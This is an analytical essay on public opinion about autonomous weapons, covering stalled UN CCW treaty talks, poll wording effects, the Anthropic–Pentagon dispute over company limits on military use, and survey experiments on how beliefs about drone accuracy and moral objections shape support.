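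States have not agreed to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. When members of the CCW, the UN weapons convention, met in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating binding rules. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such rules or were open to negotiating them. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. On 21 November, the conference gave its expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. States will decide whether to make it binding only after it is drafted.

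The draft text at the UN talks grew weaker during the last night. At about 2 a.m. it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions", but by 3:30, after Russian objections, both phrases were gone, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that states made no commitment to binding rules. The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions without consensus, and 163 states supported one on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

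Pollsters therefore have no treaty text to ask about, so when a poll mentions a ban, respondents have to imagine which weapons it would cover.

### Polls on the weapons

In the broadest poll so far, which Ipsos ran in December 2020 with nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries, 62% opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch notes that in ten of the countries, the sample represented a richer and better-connected population than the country as a whole. A 2018 survey of 26 of the same countries found 61% opposed. According to Amnesty International (2019), a nearly identical survey in January 2017 had found 56%, but it covered only 23 countries, so some of the increase may come from the choice of countries. Opinion varied widely between countries in 2018. In India, 50% supported the use of such weapons and 37% opposed it, while in the United States 24% supported it and 52% opposed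 it.

Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* shows that the 2018 poll question described the weapons as systems that "would be capable" of selecting and attacking targets independently, unlike current drones, "where humans select and attack targets". Human Rights Watch calls the 2020 survey identical. Humans did select the targets of most drones, but the Israeli Harpy finds its own. Respondents who thought that armies already used such weapons therefore read the opposite just before answering. This makes the poll better evidence of opinion on a future weapon than on weapons already in service.

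In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), conducted for ITIF on 25 February, 79% of 1,976 American adults said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Only 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49% wanted it to research them without deploying them and 13% opposed even research. A ban on deployment would therefore suit about 62% of Americans.

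Question wording changes the result even when the same people answer. In March 2026, ARI asked 2,200 adults several questions about human control. The table compares three of those questions with one from another poll that month.

| Question | For human control, or against the AI use | For AI deciding alone, or for the AI use | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should decisions about lethal force involve "meaningful human judgment"? (ARI) | 75% | 11% | 14% |
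| Should a human operator have to approve lethal force before an AI system can take a life? (ARI) | 73% | 12% | 15% |
| Should AI weapons "ever be allowed to decide on their own" when to take a life? (ARI) | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| Do you support the military using AI to select military targets? (Quinnipiac University) | 51% | 36% | 13% |

In the ARI poll, 29% would let AI weapons decide to kill on their own, but only 12% opposed a rule requiring human approval, so at least one respondent in seven accepted autonomous killing without opposing the rule that would forbid it. A likely cause is yes-saying, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content, because agreeing with the rule meant favouring human control while agreeing with the other statement meant favouring machine autonomy. If the two statements were exact opposites, the best estimate of support for human control would be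 66%, the average of the 75% who backed the rule and the 57% who rejected autonomous decisions. But someone may want human judgement in general and still allow a rare exception.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used strong methods, with live interviewers calling a random sample of 1,397 adults, but its question about military targets was ambiguous. "Using AI to select military targets" could mean software that recommends targets to an officer, or a weapon that picks its own. Someone who accepts the software but rejects the weapon has no good answer. Different readings might also explain some of the gap between generations. The youngest adults opposed this use by 69% to 24%, while people born before 1946 supported it by 47% to 32%.

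### Polls on limits set by companies

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon led several pollsters to ask whether an AI company may restrict what armed forces do with its models. More Americans favoured the company's right to do so than opposed it, but the margin depended on the answer choices offered.

In Morning Consult's poll, 67% said that technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on how people use their products, even if the government disagrees. When asked to choose, 53% supported letting AI companies restrict their technology and 29% supported giving the military full access for national security. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) surveyed 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March and offered a compromise as a third option. It found that 42% supported the company's right to decide, 23% a compromise, and 17% the military's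 right to use the technology. ARI asked what the government should do if a company refuses to allow certain uses. In response, 41% said it should negotiate limits or safeguards, 12% said it should require the company to allow the uses, 16% said it should ban the company from doing business in the United States, and 31% were not sure.

Answers also seem to depend on whether the question names politicians, since such a question partly measures loyalty to them. In February, 43% of Republicans told Morning Consult that companies should be allowed to set restrictions. When Change Research described the dispute and named Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, 14% of Republicans sided with Anthropic and 62% with Hegseth. Among Democrats, 78% sided with Anthropic and 4% with Hegseth. The name may not account for the whole difference between the two polls, because they differ in other ways and the Pentagon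 labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk between them.

Morning Consult found that 56% of respondents had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute, and 12% had heard "a lot", so their answers must have depended heavily on how pollsters described it. Change Research told respondents that Anthropic's rules limit military uses to prevent misuse, apparently without naming the two uses that the company refused. A respondent could have thought that Anthropic had refused to work with the military at all. Nobody appears to have tested whether correcting that mistake would increase support for the company.

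### Experiments on accuracy, responsibility and dignity

*Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) provides the best evidence that factual beliefs matter. In June 2022, the researchers recruited 999 American adults through Prolific, an online survey platform, with quotas for gender and party. Participants read about a fictional UN-mandated operation against the militant group Boko Haram in Nigeria. A commander wanted to strike a suspected training camp in a village and could use either of two drones. A human pilot chose the target for one, and a computer program chose it for the other. Everyone read that either drone might mistake civilians for insurgents.

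Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka randomly divided the participants into five groups. The first group learned nothing about error rates. The second read that the remote-controlled and autonomous drones had been equally likely to misidentify civilians in earlier operations. The third read this too, and that officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killings. The fourth read that the remote-controlled drone was somewhat more likely to misidentify civilians, and the fifth read that it was much more likely to. All participants then chose between the two drones.

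Among respondents given no information about error rates, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone. The researchers report the other differences as odds ratios. The odds are the share who chose the autonomous drone divided by the share who did not, so 7% means odds of 0.07 ÷ 0.93, or 0.075. Telling respondents that the risks were equal multiplied the odds by 2.01, to 0.151, which is a share of 0.151 ÷ 1.151, or 13%. The other shares in the table come from the same calculation, which assumes that the odds ratios are not adjusted for respondents' other characteristics.

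| Information about the risk to civilians | Odds compared with the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | × 2.01 | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the remote-controlled drone | × 10.24 | about 61% |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | × 1.24 (not significant) | about 66% |

The jump from 13% to 61% is very large for a survey experiment. Once people believed the autonomous drone was safer for civilians, most chose it, and a bigger safety advantage added little support. About a third still refused it when the advantage was bigger.

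The increase from 7% to 13% is smaller and less certain, since it amounts to roughly a dozen people in groups of about 200. It suggests that some participants had assumed the autonomous drone was more dangerous. A separate survey of 300 Americans supports this. They read the same story without error rates and estimated the risk of misidentification at around 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. However, those who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the remote-controlled drone, so beliefs about error cannot explain all of the aversion.

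These estimates cannot be scored as right or wrong, because no public data compare the two kinds of drone in similar attacks. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka based their own figures partly on records of US drone strikes, which suggest that about one in eight people killed was a civilian. The civilian share of deaths is not the same as the risk of misidentifying a target, but it is weak evidence that people may overestimate the errors of both drones.

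Telling people that officers would be accountable had no significant effect. In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilians killed by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely to choose that drone. The single sentence about officers may also have been too weak to reassure anyone.

The evidence on dignity is correlational. A month after the experiment, 836 of the participants were asked whether even terrorists deserve to be treated with dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an autonomous execution machine would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously than other methods. People with stronger concerns about these issues were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. The link depended on the information they had received, and many people with such concerns apparently set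 them aside when the autonomous drone was safer. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by one drone and being killed by the other, though 41% thought killing by a computer program was less ethical. Many people therefore have a moral objection that they don't describe in terms of dignity.

In a later experiment, *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues tested whether these results depend on the country or the enemy. They surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, varying the information about targeting risks and describing the opponent as either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to the risks. The type of enemy made no significant difference, and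 Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. The summary does not give effect sizes, but the similar response makes it less likely that the first result was peculiar to Americans.

These experiments show what people would choose if a drone had a certain error rate, but none of them corrected a mistaken belief about real weapons. They also offered only two drones, so participants could not choose an accurate computer with a person checking its choice. Quinnipiac University offered such an option in a question about medicine. If an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% would want both the tool and a human, 14% only the human and 3% only the tool. Many of the people who picked the autonomous drone might have preferred one with a human in the loop.

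### Military need and rival countries

Support also rises when people think that the weapon is useful or that other countries are building it. Horowitz's survey experiments in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) found that opposition weakened substantially when autonomous weapons were more militarily useful than the alternatives, according to a summary by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka. Respondents to a general poll question are not told what happens if the army does without the weapon, so they may reject it partly because they see no disadvantage in doing so.

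*AI on the Battlefield?*, which surveyed 2,500 Americans, is the only one of these studies that also covered international limits. It found that telling some respondents that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons increased their support for such weapons, but did not affect their support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. The published summary gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear whether the study can rule out a small change.

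The two findings are consistent, because someone who learns that a rival is building a weapon may want their own country to have it for as long as the rival does and still want a treaty that stops both countries from having it. A campaigner therefore cannot assume that a fact which makes a weapon more popular makes a treaty less popular. The result also limits what the drone experiment can show about rules, since a commander's choice in one village has even less to do with a treaty than a national weapons programme does.

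### General outlook and principle

In a survey by Jungherr and colleagues, 9,000 people in nine countries rated six military uses of AI, including a fully autonomous defence system. The results point to influences on support other than facts about weapons. The researchers averaged each person's ratings and calculated how the average varied with other attitudes and with age, gender, education and country. The table shows how much support, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed for each one-point increase in an attitude when the others stayed the same.

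| Attitude | Change in support |
|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.45 |
| Military force is sometimes necessary | +0.17 |
| International rules and institutions work | +0.10 |
| AI is risky for society | +0.10 |
| The major powers behave responsibly | −0.02 |
| Machines should never decide to kill | −0.01 |

Someone who rated AI's benefits two points higher than an otherwise similar person would support its military uses 0.9 points more. Two extra points of moral opposition would reduce support by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

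Moral opposition had a clear effect only for the fully autonomous lethal system, where it was most relevant. When Jungherr and colleagues analysed that system by itself, with attitudes on a common scale, the coefficient for moral opposition was −0.17, compared with −0.02 for all six uses together. Perceived benefits still had a larger effect, with a coefficient of 0.74. The researchers had not planned this analysis. The question described a defensive system, and they expect moral opposition to matter more for a weapon that attacks.

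The description may also explain why the ratings look so favourable compared with the Ipsos poll. The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89. Ipsos had asked about weapons that select and attack targets in war, without saying that they were for defence.

Surprisingly, people who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people who consider AI powerful may think their country cannot afford to go without it, or that a high risk rating partly shows that someone considers AI important. Response habits could also contribute. A person who tends to choose high numbers would report large benefits, large risks, great confidence in international rules and strong support for military AI, so the coefficients for the first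 three would be positive. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same habit should have produced a positive coefficient for moral opposition.

The survey asked for forecasts, such as whether AI will bring economic growth or help humanity deal with existential threats. It did not ask what any weapon can do, so it does not show that knowledge is unimportant. People who expect great benefits from AI may also believe that it makes fewer targeting mistakes, which could partly explain their support. But the results do suggest that a person's overall view of AI may limit the effect of correcting a belief about one weapon. About 5% of the variation in support was between countries, so national context explains much less than differences among people in the same country.

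### What each mistake would do

The experiments test a few of the mistakes people could make about autonomous weapons. The effects of the other mistakes on policy views are inferred, and sometimes even their direction is unclear.

| Mistaken belief | Probable effect on policy views | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons are more accurate than they really are | More support for using them, perhaps less for a ban | Effect on use tested in an invented scenario; effect on a ban inferred |
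| Autonomous weapons are less accurate than they really are | Less support for using them, perhaps more for a ban | Effect on use tested in an invented scenario; effect on a ban inferred |
| AI weapons now routinely choose and kill people by themselves | Could raise or lower support for a ban | Inferred |
| Autonomous weapons do not exist yet | Could raise or lower support for a ban | Inferred |
| US policy already requires a person to approve every strike | Less support for a new rule | Inferred |
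| Anthropic refused all military use of its AI | Less support for company limits | Inferred |

How much correcting beliefs about accuracy would change support for autonomous weapons depends on how accurate the weapons actually are. If autonomous and remote-controlled drones were equally accurate, telling people so might raise the share who prefer the autonomous one from 7% to 13%, and most would still reject it. If autonomous drones were clearly safer for civilians, the share might rise to about 61%. If they were more dangerous, people who already thought so would need no correction. An exaggerated claim that AI weapons make fewer mistakes could therefore win a lot of support for them, and manufacturers and governments have an incentive to make one. But many people would first have to change their minds, because in February 2026, 75% of Americans thought AI was not yet reliable enough to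 make life-or-death military decisions without human oversight.

Someone who mistakenly believes that machines already routinely kill without human decisions may see a treaty as urgent, or may conclude that it is too late for a ban or that their own country must keep up. The experiment on rivals' weapons gives some support to the last possibility, but participants were told about the development of such weapons, not their routine use.

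Public statements can encourage this mistake without being false. Løvold reports that the head of Stop Killer Robots said after the November talks that "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle" was in use on the battlefield. The phrase groups software that recommends targets with weapons that attack by themselves. ABC News reports a narrower claim from activists, that drones which strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but have not been widely rolled out. An experiment could show each half of a sample a different one of these descriptions, check what people then believe about current weapons, and ask both halves about the same treaty.

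Some people who think autonomous weapons exist only in science fiction may see no need for a treaty, while others may find it easier to ban a weapon that no army depends on. Correcting this belief could also raise or lower support for a ban, depending on the example used. Someone who learns how Phalanx defends ships may decide that a general ban goes too far, while someone who reads about the drones in Libya may want one sooner. A fair test would need both examples, because using only one could largely determine the result.

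**Existing rules.** The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike. In the ARI poll, 73% wanted US policy to require such approval, but the question did not measure how many thought it already did. Those people would believe they were supporting the existing rules, and might pay little attention to a campaign to change them even though they agree with its aim. This mistake would be easy to correct, and it bears directly on a decision facing the Pentagon and Congress.

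Young and Carpenter found that calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" had no significant overall effect. In the four-country survey by Bode and colleagues, many people said popular culture had influenced their views on regulation, but this does not show that they held false beliefs about real weapons.

### Why a moral objection can survive better facts

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka call concerns about autonomous weapons "contingent" if they depend on the state of technology and "non-contingent" if they don't. Someone who opposes these weapons because they hit the wrong people has a contingent concern, and evidence that a new model makes fewer mistakes than human pilots removes that reason. The same evidence doesn't contradict the non-contingent view that a machine should never decide to kill anyone, because that view doesn't depend on how often machines err.

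Moral objections to autonomous weapons and worries about technical failures are both common. In 2020, Ipsos asked opponents of the weapons what concerned them most and let them give more than one reason. Of these opponents, 66% said that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, 53% said that they would be unaccountable, and 42% mentioned technical failures. Since 62% of all respondents were opposed, about 41% of the public opposed the weapons at least partly on moral grounds (0.66 × 0.62). If every other opponent changed sides or became unsure after learning that the weapons were accurate, opposition would fall from 62% to 41%, which is still almost twice the 21% who supported the weapons in the survey.

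The drone experiment suggests that this calculation overestimates how firm moral objections are. People who said that only humans should be allowed to kill humans were still more willing to choose the autonomous drone when it was safer for civilians. Some may have discovered that they really cared about accuracy, while others may have kept their objection but decided that the civilians' lives mattered more. Participants had to choose between two drones that would both kill people, with no option to call off the strike. Someone who still objected could pick the autonomous drone and also vote for a treaty, hoping that no commander would face that choice.

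Moral objections can also include factual assumptions. One participant in the drone experiment preferred the human pilot because humans have compassion and computers don't. That killing requires compassion is a value judgement, but whether a pilot watching a screen will show it is a factual question, and evidence could weaken the participant's belief. Likewise, someone who objects that nobody would be responsible for a machine's mistakes is partly predicting how courts and armies would behave. After learning more, a person may give up such an objection, or may keep the principle and find a better argument for it.

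A survey can separate the two kinds of objection by asking supporters of a ban a second question: "If tests showed that these weapons harmed fewer civilians than weapons controlled by people, would you still support a ban?" Those who say no have a contingent objection, and their support could fall as the technology improves, or as people come to believe that it has. Those who say yes may be wrong about many facts, but correcting their beliefs about accuracy would probably not change their support. People are poor at predicting their own reactions, so researchers should also give the information to a random half of the sample and compare the two halves' support for the ban.
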